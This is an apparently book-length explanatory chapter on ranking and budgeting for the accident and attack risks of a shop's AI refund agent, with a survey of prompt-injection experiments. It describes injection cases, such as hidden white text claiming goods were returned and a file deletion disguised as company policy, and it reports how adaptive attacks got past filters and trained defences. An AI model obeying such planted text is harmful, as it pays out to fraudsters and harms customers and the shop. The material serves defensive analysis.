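The main weakness of simulating attackers is that someone has to guess what they want and know, and a bad guess will still produce a precise-looking probability. Ezell, an analyst whose approach Brown and Cox had criticised, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

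They are right about the logic. But a counterexample shows only that a formula can mislead, not how often it does. Their evidence that expert forecasts do slightly worse than random guesses comes from political and military events, which are very different from refund fraud. An annual figure seems defensible for common, untargeted attacks. For a new trick like the white text, Fellside would do better to write down two or three scenarios and see which controls work in all of them.

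### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. A filter that halves the chance per attempt still leaves the attacker with a 39% chance over 100 attempts. A measured attack success rate can be used as the chance per attempt, provided the testers say what they counted as one attempt. The formula matters much less for accidents, because an honest customer whose email confuses the agent has no reason to send 99 more.

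Attempts are independent if the result of one does not affect the next, but in practice this often isn't the case. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a model that detects phishing. An attacker whose first 100 messages fail learns from them when writing the next one, so a calculation that gives every message the same chance of success will underestimate the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. After one message works, the attacker will reuse it, and the chance of success per attempt may rise from 1% to nearly 100%.

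The formula can also overstate the danger. The 1% might be the share of shops whose agents fall for a particular message, with each agent always reacting to it in the same way. Sending it to Fellside 100 times would then be no more likely to succeed than sending it once, which has a 1% chance. Sending it to 100 shops chosen at random would still find at least one victim about 63% of the time. Fellside can also limit n by blocking an account after five failures. This lowers the chance given by the formula to about 5%, unless the attacker can open new accounts faster than Fellside closes them.

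### Harm to outsiders

Even a perfect estimate of Fellside's losses would leave out some of the harm. If a neighbour falls for a fake delivery notice that the agent drafted, she loses the money and Fellside may lose nothing. Accidents can also harm others without costing Fellside anything. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds to people who write poor English will appear to save Fellside money.

Security teams' usual measures don't help much in ranking attacks against accidents. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), they still work for conventional vulnerabilities but need additions to cover harm to users, especially when one decision by an agent sets off others. Touzet and colleagues find a similar split between international standards. Because ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, focuses more on risk to the organisation itself,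 they prefer the definition of risk behind many product-safety standards.

The usual remedy is to count the outside harm. Under NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces, organisations should document the likelihood and size of effects on individuals, communities and society as well as on themselves. One objection is that somebody has to price a leaked address or a ruined holiday, and a manager who wants a low total can choose a low price. Another is double counting. If Fellside compensates the neighbour, the same £800 could appear as both her loss and Fellside's.

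Both problems are easier to handle if the register keeps outsiders' losses separate and records them in plain units, such as "300 addresses leaked", before anyone puts a price on them. The directors can then argue openly about the price. Some may say that other people's losses aren't the company's business, but they would at least see which losses they were choosing to ignore.

### Rare disasters

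Averages also make a rare disaster look like a routine expense. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that criminals get hold of Fellside's entire customer database, which would cost the company £20m. The expected annual loss is £20,000, about the same as for misread emails. Fellside can pay for misread emails every year without much trouble, but a £20m loss would put it out of business.

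One response is to replace the single figure with a range or a curve. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a hierarchy of methods that starts with naming the hazard and the worst case and works up to a single best estimate. The next level is a curve showing the chance of losing at least £10,000, at least £100,000 and so on. The top level is a family of curves, which also shows how much the experts disagree. Rios Insua and colleagues use a utility function, which can give one very large loss more weight than many small losses with the same total.

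Honest ranges are often too wide to rank risks. The estimated loss from the white text runs from £360 to £187,200 a year, which covers nearly every other risk Fellside faces. But the width only matters if the decision depends on where the true figure lies, because, as Brown and Cox point out, information has no value if it can't change a decision. If Fellside would add a warehouse check for any loss above £300 a year, it has no reason to pay a consultant to narrow the range.

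The other response is to set minimum requirements that every system must meet before anyone compares costs. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else. The capability thresholds that some AI developers use are a related idea, although *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* objects that capabilities are only the source of a risk. Fellside might require that its agent can never open more than one customer's record at a time, however unlikely a large leak seems.

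A company that adds a requirement after every scare could spend its whole budget before it compares anything, and might pay £200,000 to prevent £5,000 of harm. It should therefore set few requirements, and only for harms that would ruin the company or that it has no right to impose on other people.

It is also hard to guarantee anything about a learned model. Touzet and colleagues admit that the opacity of current AI is an obstacle, and Khlaaf notes that methods such as formal verification, which engineers use to prove that ordinary software behaves as intended, don't transfer to machine-learning models. David C's answer is the practical one, which is to put the limit in ordinary code outside the model. Fellside, for example, can write a database rule that refuses a request for 10,000 records, even though it can't prove that the agent will never make one.

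### Three ways to map a risk

An estimate also needs an explanation of how the harm could happen. A fault tree starts from one harm, such as "Fellside refunds goods it never received", and works back to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means any one of several failures is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. For Fellside to make this mistake on a large refund, the agent must accept a false claim AND the human reviewer must miss it.

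If the two failures are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities, but they may share a cause. Suppose the warehouse's records arrive late one day in ten. On normal days the agent accepts 5% of false claims and the reviewer misses 10% of those. On late days the agent accepts 50% and the reviewer misses 80% of those. The averages over all days are 9.5% for the agent and 17% for the reviewer, and multiplying them gives an estimate that 1.6% of false claims get through. The true figure is (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8), or about 4.5%.

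A Bayesian network is designed to be updated when new evidence arrives, such as late records, though a careful analyst could also add these to the fault tree. The network is a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Touzet and colleagues caution that the arrows are a strong assumption that can be hard to check.

Neither figure would hold for a fraudster who had noticed when the warehouse runs late. He would send his claims only on those days, and 40% of them would get through. To include him, the analyst has to add his decision to the diagram, as Rios Insua and colleagues do for their rival company.

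In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each giving instructions and receiving feedback, and asks which instructions would be unsafe, and when. This can reveal harm that occurs even when every part works as designed. For example, Fellside's agent might correctly follow a rule to pay within an hour while the warehouse correctly updates its records overnight. STPA also allows for attackers. In Touzet and colleagues' example, an automated checker approves a disguised request for dangerous biology instructions while the human override is delayed. But STPA gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show where to rank the risks it finds.

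| Method | What it represents well | What it leaves out or handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that lead to one named harm | Harm that occurs when nothing has failed; shared causes that the analyst overlooks; an attacker's choices |
| STPA | Unsafe instructions and missing feedback among people, models and software | How likely the harm is |
| Bayesian network | Shared causes, uncertainty and new evidence | An attacker's choices, unless the analyst adds them |

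Khlaaf thinks fault trees are a poor fit for AI altogether. They come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of its design, so the same conditions can produce the same failure every time. Touzet and colleagues are more willing to adapt the old methods. Fellside could use a fault tree to find where one control would block several routes to the same harm, but still distrust any probability calculated for that harm.

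### A joint risk register

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) describes a single register for the safety and security risks of agents. Each entry must come from a part of the system, involve a type of failure (by the agent, by a tool or through outside manipulation) and lead to a recognised hazard. One of its examples is an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated queries, which counts as a security risk even though nobody attacked anything. A register for all three kinds of risk needs a little more, because it also has to support a ranking. Fellside's manager could build one like this:

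1. Give each weakness one row, and describe how it leads to harm. The agent's readiness to believe customers about the warehouse gets a single row, whoever takes advantage of it.
2. Record the cause as an accident, an attack or both. If it is an attack, note whether the attacker is likely to study Fellside or is trying every shop.
3. List everyone who could be harmed, including people who have never dealt with the company. Describe their losses in plain units before converting them into money.
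4. Check the row against the minimum requirements. If it fails one, fix the weakness or switch the feature off before going any further.
5. Estimate a yearly range. For accidents and untargeted attacks, use past counts. For targeted attacks, write a mild scenario and a bad one, stating what the attacker knows and how many attempts he can make.
6. Write down the evidence. NIST's framework suggests expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* suggests keeping only risks that have research or case studies behind them, but this could exclude a new kind of attack. It seems safer to keep the row and label the figure a guess.
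7. Rank the rows whose ranges don't overlap. Where they do overlap, look for more evidence only if it could change what the company does.
8. Estimate the attack rows again whenever Fellside changes a control, gives the agent a new tool or hears of a new trick.

Part of the finished register might look like this:

| Weakness | Cause | Who loses, and how much a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads muddled emails | Accident | Fellside, £15,000 to £21,000 | A year of refund records |
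| Agent believes customers about returned goods | Both | Fellside, £2,400 to £189,000 | Records of honest mistakes (about £2,000); one fraud; the rest is a guess |
| One password opens the refund system | Attack | Fellside, £6,000 to £30,000 | One theft; figures from similar shops |
| Agent will draft fake delivery notices | Attack | Outsiders, £0 to £5,000; Fellside, nothing directly | One case; the amount is a guess |

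The manager has to deal with the customer database first. It has no row yet because the agent can still open every record, which fails a minimum requirement. Among the other rows, the only ranking she can safely make is to put the fake notices below the misread emails and the password. The second row's range overlaps all the others, but a warehouse check may be cheap enough to buy even if the true figure is at the bottom of that range. If she buys it, she should look at the password row again, because a fraudster who can no longer fool the agent may try the supervisor.

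## Theory: dividing a budget when one control reduces several risks

Fellside's manager has ranked her risks, but she has to buy controls, and one control may reduce several risks. She also has to decide how much to spend in total. Economists have studied how much a company should spend against a single cyber risk, and how a government should divide its money between protection from terrorists and from natural disasters. Their models help with parts of her problem, though she needs some extra arithmetic for controls that reduce several risks.

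### How much to spend on one risk

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a company deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Write v for the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and L for the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The expected loss is then v × L. If the company spends an extra z dollars, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

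[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that returns diminish, so this point arrives well before the risk has gone. One formula that behaves this way is

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β describe how much protection the money buys. In one of their examples, v is 1, L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and so saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would cut the chance from a half to a third and save only about $67,000. The best amount is exactly $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss.

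For this formula and one other, v^(αz + 1), Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (where e is about 2.718), or about 37%, of the expected loss. The best amount is often far lower. In the example above, the company should spend nothing extra if v were 0.25 or less.

Under the second formula, the best amount to spend rises and then falls as information becomes more vulnerable, because very exposed information costs too much to protect. With the same α and L, extra spending pays only if an attack's chance of success starts between roughly 10% and 70%. If the white text follows this pattern, a filter that cuts a fraudster's chance of success from 95% to 90% may be a waste of money. Fellside might do better to limit how much the fraudster can take, but Gordon and Loeb leave this option out because they treat the cost of a breach as fixed.

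Gordon and Loeb make several other simplifying assumptions. The company faces one kind of threat, and spending more doesn't change how often attackers try. It judges losses by their average, so they exclude losses large enough to ruin it. It can spend in small steps with no set-up fee. For the two formulas, a fee would add its full amount to the best total spend. A $40,000 fee against an expected loss of $400,000 would therefore raise that total, as a share of the expected loss, by ten percentage points.

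Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every formula that meets their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He used a threat that a company can eliminate completely by spending b dollars:

S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from then on

With k just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. He then adjusted the formula to meet all the original conditions without changing this result. If he dropped a technical requirement about smoothness and let k fall towards 1, the best amount could approach 100%, because each dollar then reduces the loss by nearly as much as the one before. For example, if spending $95,000 steadily reduces an expected loss of $100,000 to nothing, the company should spend the full $95,000, which is 95% of the expected loss.

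*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov have extended the 37% result to a wide range of formulas. The result holds whenever each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before, or a smaller one. Fellside cannot check whether its own controls meet this condition, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of the original formulas describes a real vulnerability. The 37% figure is a fair reason to question a very expensive proposal, but it would be a poor spending target.

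Gordon and Loeb also say that they haven't modelled attackers who change their strategy, or a single investment that protects several things at once, both of which matter a good deal to Fellside.

### Dividing money between attackers and accidents

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, tackle the first omission. They wrote after the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina, when the US government was trying to prepare for both kinds of event. In their model, a defender spends d₁ on protection from attack and d₂ on protection from disaster, while an attacker chooses how much effort, a, to put in. P₁ is the chance that an attack does damage, and P₂ is the chance that a disaster does. For a single target, each side tries to make its own total as large as possible:

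attacker: P₁(a, d₁) × his gain − cost of a

defender: −[P₁(a, d₁) + P₂(d₂)] × her loss − cost of (d₁ + d₂)

Adding the two probabilities is a reasonable approximation when both are small. If the defender spends money on both kinds of protection, the last dollar spent on each should prevent the same amount of harm. This is ordinary budgeting advice, but to work out how much harm a dollar prevents against the attacker, she has to predict how he will respond.

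He may respond by trying harder. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, the chance of damage is a / [10 × (a + d₁ + 1)], and each unit of effort costs the attacker one unit of value. If success is worth 500 units to him, the formula gives these results:

| Spending on defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage | Chance if his effort had stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
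| 4 | 10.8 | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 10.4 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

Up to 11.5 units of defence, the attacker partly offsets each increase by trying harder. Beyond that he reduces his effort, and at 49 units he gives up. A defender who assumed the attacker's effort was constant would overestimate the benefit of moderate spending and underestimate the benefit of spending enough to deter him. An attacker who valued success at less than 40 units would never respond to more defence by trying harder.

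Zhuang and Bier also find that the defender usually does at least as well if the attacker sees her defences before he decides, so they advise her to advertise them. This advice suits a second proof of identity at login, which works just as well when a thief knows about it. It is poor advice for a filter that looks for suspicious wording, because a fraudster who knows how it works can word his messages to avoid it.

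When there are several targets, the attacker can redirect effort between them. In a two-target example, Zhuang and Bier give the attacker a mild interest in the first target and a much stronger interest in the second. If the first target were the only one, the defender would protect it against attack and ignore disasters. With both targets, the attacker concentrates on the second, so the defender protects the second against attack and the first against disaster. As the number of targets grows, protecting each one against attack becomes less worthwhile relative to protecting against disasters.

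On this basis they suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism. That is a bold conclusion to draw from a model with no data, and they say the model is meant for qualitative insight. They also assume that each side knows the other's options and possible gains and losses.

Some of the reasoning does carry over to Fellside. Mistaken refunds and criminals who try stolen passwords on every shop they find can take the place of natural disasters. The targets are the agent, the refund system and the supervisor's account. Zhuang and Bier make an exception for broad measures such as border security, which protect many targets at once. Fellside's nearest equivalent is the rule that a second person must approve large refunds.

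The 2007 model keeps the two kinds of protection separate, so it can't represent how this rule also catches honest mistakes. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds a third option that protects against both terrorism and natural disaster. This option is the closest counterpart to a shared control in this line of work.

### How controls affect each other

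Before the manager can add up the benefits of two controls, she has to know whether one changes what the other does. Engineers who protect industrial plants use four categories for this. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, take them from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015). Each has a counterpart at Fellside:

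| Relation | Meaning | Example with Fellside's agent | What to do in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | Safety depends on security, or the reverse | A check against the warehouse records prevents mistaken refunds only if intruders can't edit those records | Value the check and the protection of the records together |
| Reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | Limiting the agent to the sender's own orders reduces the harm from both mistakes and prompt injection | Count both benefits, but the cost only once |
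| Conflict | A measure for one makes the other worse | Keeping full copies of emails to study the agent's mistakes gives a thief more to steal | Subtract the added risk |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Testing the agent on muddled English has no effect on password theft | Add the benefits separately |

The engineers' standard example of conflict is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. The relation between safety and security can also change with circumstances. A case study in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) showed the same events interacting in very different ways. Fellside, for example, might suspend the agent whenever it receives a suspicious email. On a quiet day this would stop a fraud and perhaps a few mistakes, but during a recall of a dangerous stove it could leave hundreds of worried customers without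 an answer.

These categories don't supply any numbers, so the manager will have to make her own estimates. Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen methods of modelling safety and security together and found that none had introduced a new measure of the trade-offs between the two. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses a pipeline case study to describe a method that ranks accidental and malicious causes in one list. The method covers only causes that lead to a safety problem, so it would leave out a fraud that costs money without endangering anyone.

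### One budget or three

Fellside's losses are too small to show the problem clearly, so imagine that an American chain buys the company and uses its agent in every shop. The chain and all its figures are invented. It expects to lose $400,000 a year to stolen logins, $300,000 to wrong refunds and $500,000 to prompt injection, a total of $1.2m. Each risk has its own team, and there are four controls on offer:

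| Control | Yearly cost | Cut in stolen-login losses | Cut in wrong-refund losses | Cut in prompt-injection losses | Total saved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger login | $60,000 | 70% | – | – | $280,000 | $220,000 |
| Answer checking | $80,000 | – | 60% | – | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| Injection filter, on a fixed test | $50,000 | – | – | 80% | $400,000 | $350,000 |
| Injection filter, under adaptive attack | $50,000 | – | – | 10% | $50,000 | $0 |
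| Tighter agent permissions | $120,000 | 20% | 50% | 60% | $530,000 | $410,000 |

The filter has two rows because a fixed list of known attacks is a much easier test than an adaptive attacker. The permissions have only one row, on the assumption that ordinary code enforces them and clever wording does not affect that code.

Tighter permissions have the largest net benefit, but no team would choose them first. The security team would spend $120,000 to save $80,000. The safety team would gain $30,000, compared with $100,000 from answer checking. The AI security team would gain $180,000, compared with $350,000 from the filter as measured on the fixed test. If that team had tested the filter with adaptive attacks instead, it would have seen no net benefit and chosen the permissions.

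Suppose the chain has $180,000 and gives each team $60,000. The security team buys the stronger login and the AI security team buys the filter. The safety team can't afford anything that would help it, and $70,000 goes unspent. The two purchases save $680,000 on the fixed test but only $330,000 under adaptive attack.

A manager with the whole $180,000 could buy the stronger login and the tighter permissions. Both reduce losses from stolen logins, but she can't simply add 70% and 20%, because the permissions can only work on the losses that the login fails to prevent. If the two controls work independently, the combined cut is

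1 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 76%

which saves $304,000. Adding $150,000 on wrong refunds and $300,000 on prompt injection brings the total to $754,000, and leaves $446,000 of expected losses.

This comparison slightly overstates the joint budget's advantage, because the manager spends all the money and the teams don't. After costs, she is $574,000 ahead, while the teams are $570,000 ahead on the fixed test, which is practically a tie. Under adaptive attack, the teams' figure drops to $220,000. The main reason to buy jointly is therefore that the filter is weak against adaptive attacks.

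The result also depends on the size of the budget. With another $10,000, the chain could buy the login, the answer checking and the filter together. Going by the fixed test, these three controls would save $860,000, more than the login and permissions. Under adaptive attack, they would save $510,000, which is less. After costs, the three controls save more than the login and permissions only if the filter prevents more than about 61% of the losses from prompt injection.

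The teams could reach the manager's answer by bargaining. The safety and AI security teams have $120,000 between them, exactly the price of the permissions. The safety team has good reason to agree, since it can't buy anything else. But the AI security team would have to give up a filter that seems to save it $400,000 for a share in permissions that save it $300,000. It will probably refuse unless it has seen the adaptive result.

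The security team would benefit from the permissions without paying for them, which economists call free riding. *Effects of Degree Correlations in Interdependent Security* (2017) describes how free riding leads separate parties to under-invest in protection that also benefits their neighbours. Teams in one company have an advantage over separate firms because a director can order them to contribute.

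Rules of thumb can also mislead when each team applies them alone. The cost of the permissions is 40% of the losses from wrong refunds but only 10% of the chain's combined losses. A safety team that applied the 37% ceiling to wrong refunds alone would reject the permissions as too expensive.

### When attackers take another route

If prompt injection becomes unprofitable, some of the fraudsters may turn to stolen logins. Suppose this raises losses from stolen logins, before any controls, from $400,000 to $600,000. The stronger login and tighter permissions still leave 24% of that, so the remaining loss rises from $96,000 to $144,000, and the chain's total remaining loss rises from $446,000 to $494,000.

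The increase is fairly small because the stronger login was already in place. If the chain had bought only the permissions, the same shift would have added $160,000 to its losses and cut the permissions' total saving from $530,000 to $370,000. So the login's value depends partly on what the chain does about prompt injection, even though the login does nothing to stop it.

Kolb and colleagues describe a difference between fault trees and attack trees that helps to explain the shift. If two independent faults have a 50% and a 40% chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one of them does is 70%, and repairing the first lowers it to 40%. Analysts usually assume that an attacker with two possible routes picks the better one. If his routes have a 50% and a 40% chance of success, his overall chance is 50%, and closing the better route lowers it to 40%. The same repair therefore reduces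 the risk of an accident by 30 percentage points but the risk of a successful attack by only 10.

Real attackers may be less flexible. Someone who is good at writing deceptive emails may not know how to steal a password, and may give up or try another shop. If the attacker moves to a competitor, the chain saves money but the public is no better off. A company that counts harm to outsiders should therefore be careful about claiming the full saving.

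The shift would also have to be very large to make the joint purchase a mistake. Under adaptive attack, the login and filter leave losses of $870,000. The login and permissions would leave that much only if stolen-login losses, before controls, rose to more than five times their original level.

### Which figures decide the answer

The filter's performance matters most. Every ten percentage points are worth $50,000 a year, so the gap between its performance on the fixed test and against the adaptive attack is worth $350,000 a year. The size of the prompt-injection loss is the next most important factor. If that loss were below about $183,000 a year, the stronger login would have a larger net benefit than the permissions.

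By contrast, the overlap between the login and the permissions hardly matters. The two controls would save $730,000 if the permissions stopped only thefts that the login would have stopped anyway, and $810,000 if there were no overlap. The manager can therefore leave the 76% as a rough guess.

A real organisation could estimate its losses from wrong refunds and stolen logins as Fellside's register does, and could test answer checking on a sample of past mistakes. Suppliers will quote a price for each control, but the quote won't include the cost of inconvenience. If tighter permissions forced staff to handle 20,000 more emails a year at $5 each, the control would cost an extra $100,000 a year.

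The yearly loss from prompt injection would still be a guess, as it is in the register. The company also couldn't know how well the filter will work against every future attacker, because an adaptive test shows only what the hired testers managed in the time they had, and someone with more skill or patience may do better. The shift to stolen passwords is even harder to estimate. The company has to choose its controls before the shift happens, and if thefts rise afterwards, it can't easily tell whether the same fraudsters have switched methods or new ones have arrived.

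The manager doesn't need exact figures for all of this. If the extra $10,000 is available, she only has to ask her testers whether they expect the filter to prevent more than 61% of the prompt-injection losses when the attacker knows how it works.

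## Experiments: which controls reduce which risks

The chain's manager wants to buy the filter only if it will stop more than 61% of the losses from prompt injection when attackers know how it works. Laboratory tests measure how often a determined attacker gets past a defence, not the losses that follow, and most filters tested this way have done badly. Limits on what an agent can do have done better, though fewer researchers have tested them.

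### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

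The designers of the defences had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to them. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that repeatedly proposes wordings, scores how close each came to fooling the defended model, and rewrites the best ones. They also held an online contest in which over 500 people attacked defences by hand.

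| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| Training on known attacks (MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers) | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% and 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
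| Hidden checks (MELON) | Runs the task again without the user's request and treats any repeated action as a sign of injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-wording defences, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%.

Injections are hard to filter because successful ones often look harmless. One successful injection presented the malicious action, deleting a file, as a record-keeping step under a new company policy. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block many ordinary office messages, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Fellside would have the same trouble with an email that misquotes its returns policy, because honest customers send such emails too.

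The attackers in these tests had unusually plentiful computing power, and when they attacked a filter they had the unusual advantage of seeing its confidence score after every try. A fraudster writing to Fellside learns only whether the refund arrives. But the contestants got only limited feedback, and on one set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their figures are a poor guide to how much work an attack takes. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

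### Newer models and repeated attempts

Training on a fixed set of attacks had also failed in image recognition, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Generating new attacks during training worked there, and OpenAI has since tried something similar with language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces an attacking model that the company built because its latest models had already reached the top of the common robustness tests. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a real failure, and the models it attacks earn one for resisting and still finishing their task, so both keep improving.

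Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports OpenAI's results. One trick that GPT-Red discovered worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those typed in by the user).

However, OpenAI tested Sol with the same attacker it had used in training. Sol did much worse on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark, which hides instructions in material that the model reads. An attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, hardly lower than the 20.8% for Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5. These figures don't refute OpenAI's claim, because the two tests use different kinds of injection and the Gray Swan figures come from Anthropic, a competitor. Still, the gap is a good reason to want a test from someone who didn't train the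 model.

Anthropic published the figures in a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The table takes the results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

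| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, hidden instructions | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, hidden instructions | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
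| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, hidden instructions | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, hidden instructions | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Repeated attempts raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 4.7% for a single attempt to 63% within 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99%. It was lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

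Models seem to have become more resistant to prompt injection since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But an attack with 15 attempts is much weaker than the ones Nasr and colleagues ran, so the low figures don't mean that the newest models would resist those stronger attacks.

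The success rate of attacks also depends on the type of work the agent is doing. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, according to VentureBeat. In a web browser, where professional testers wrote attacks for 129 environments, the rate was 31.5%. A supplier could honestly quote any of these figures, so Fellside should ask for the one from the test closest to its own use, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can pay out money.

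These rates are for the models alone. Developers usually add safeguards outside the model, roughly like the chain's filter, and some of the tests compare results with and without them. With safeguards, the rate for coding attacks on Opus 4.8 fell from 7.03% to 2.09%, a cut of 70%. The rate for attacks on Opus 4.6 through its screen fell from 78.6% to 57.1% over 200 attempts, a cut of only 27%. Only the first result would justify the chain's filter. The models and tasks differed, so the number of attempts may not fully explain the gap, but if the manager buys the filter, she would be wise to budget for blocking accounts that keep attempting attacks.

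The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best result so far. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. However, 129 is not a large number. If one scenario in 50 were still vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable scenarios about 7% of the time.

Which model looks safest can also depend on whether the attacker sends a single prompt or holds a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% for single prompts to 73.3% for conversations, while for Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from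 64.9% to 30.9%. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its conversation figure from 88.3% to 43.5%, so one setting can roughly halve a company's exposure to these attacks. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the rankings may be out of date.

### Limiting what the agent can do

CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan, while a second model reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool use.

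At Fellside, the first model's plan might be to find the order number in the email, look up that order in the warehouse records, and pay if the goods are back. The second model reads the email and returns an order number. If white text in the email claims that the warehouse has received the goods, the claim has no effect, because the plan relies on the warehouse records for that fact. CaMeL stops an email from changing the agent's plan, but it doesn't check whether the email is true. If Fellside had written its process so that the plan relied on the customer's word, CaMeL would pass a false claim along.

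The main test of CaMeL used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates settings such as an office calendar and Slack messages. It has 70 tools, 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals. In a typical case, the user asks how many appointments she has today, while an attacker uses planted text to try to make the agent send a security code to a stranger. Testers can count how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes and how many attacks succeed.

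CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its performance on the ordinary tasks "comparable" to an unprotected agent's, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. CaMeL was also far more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

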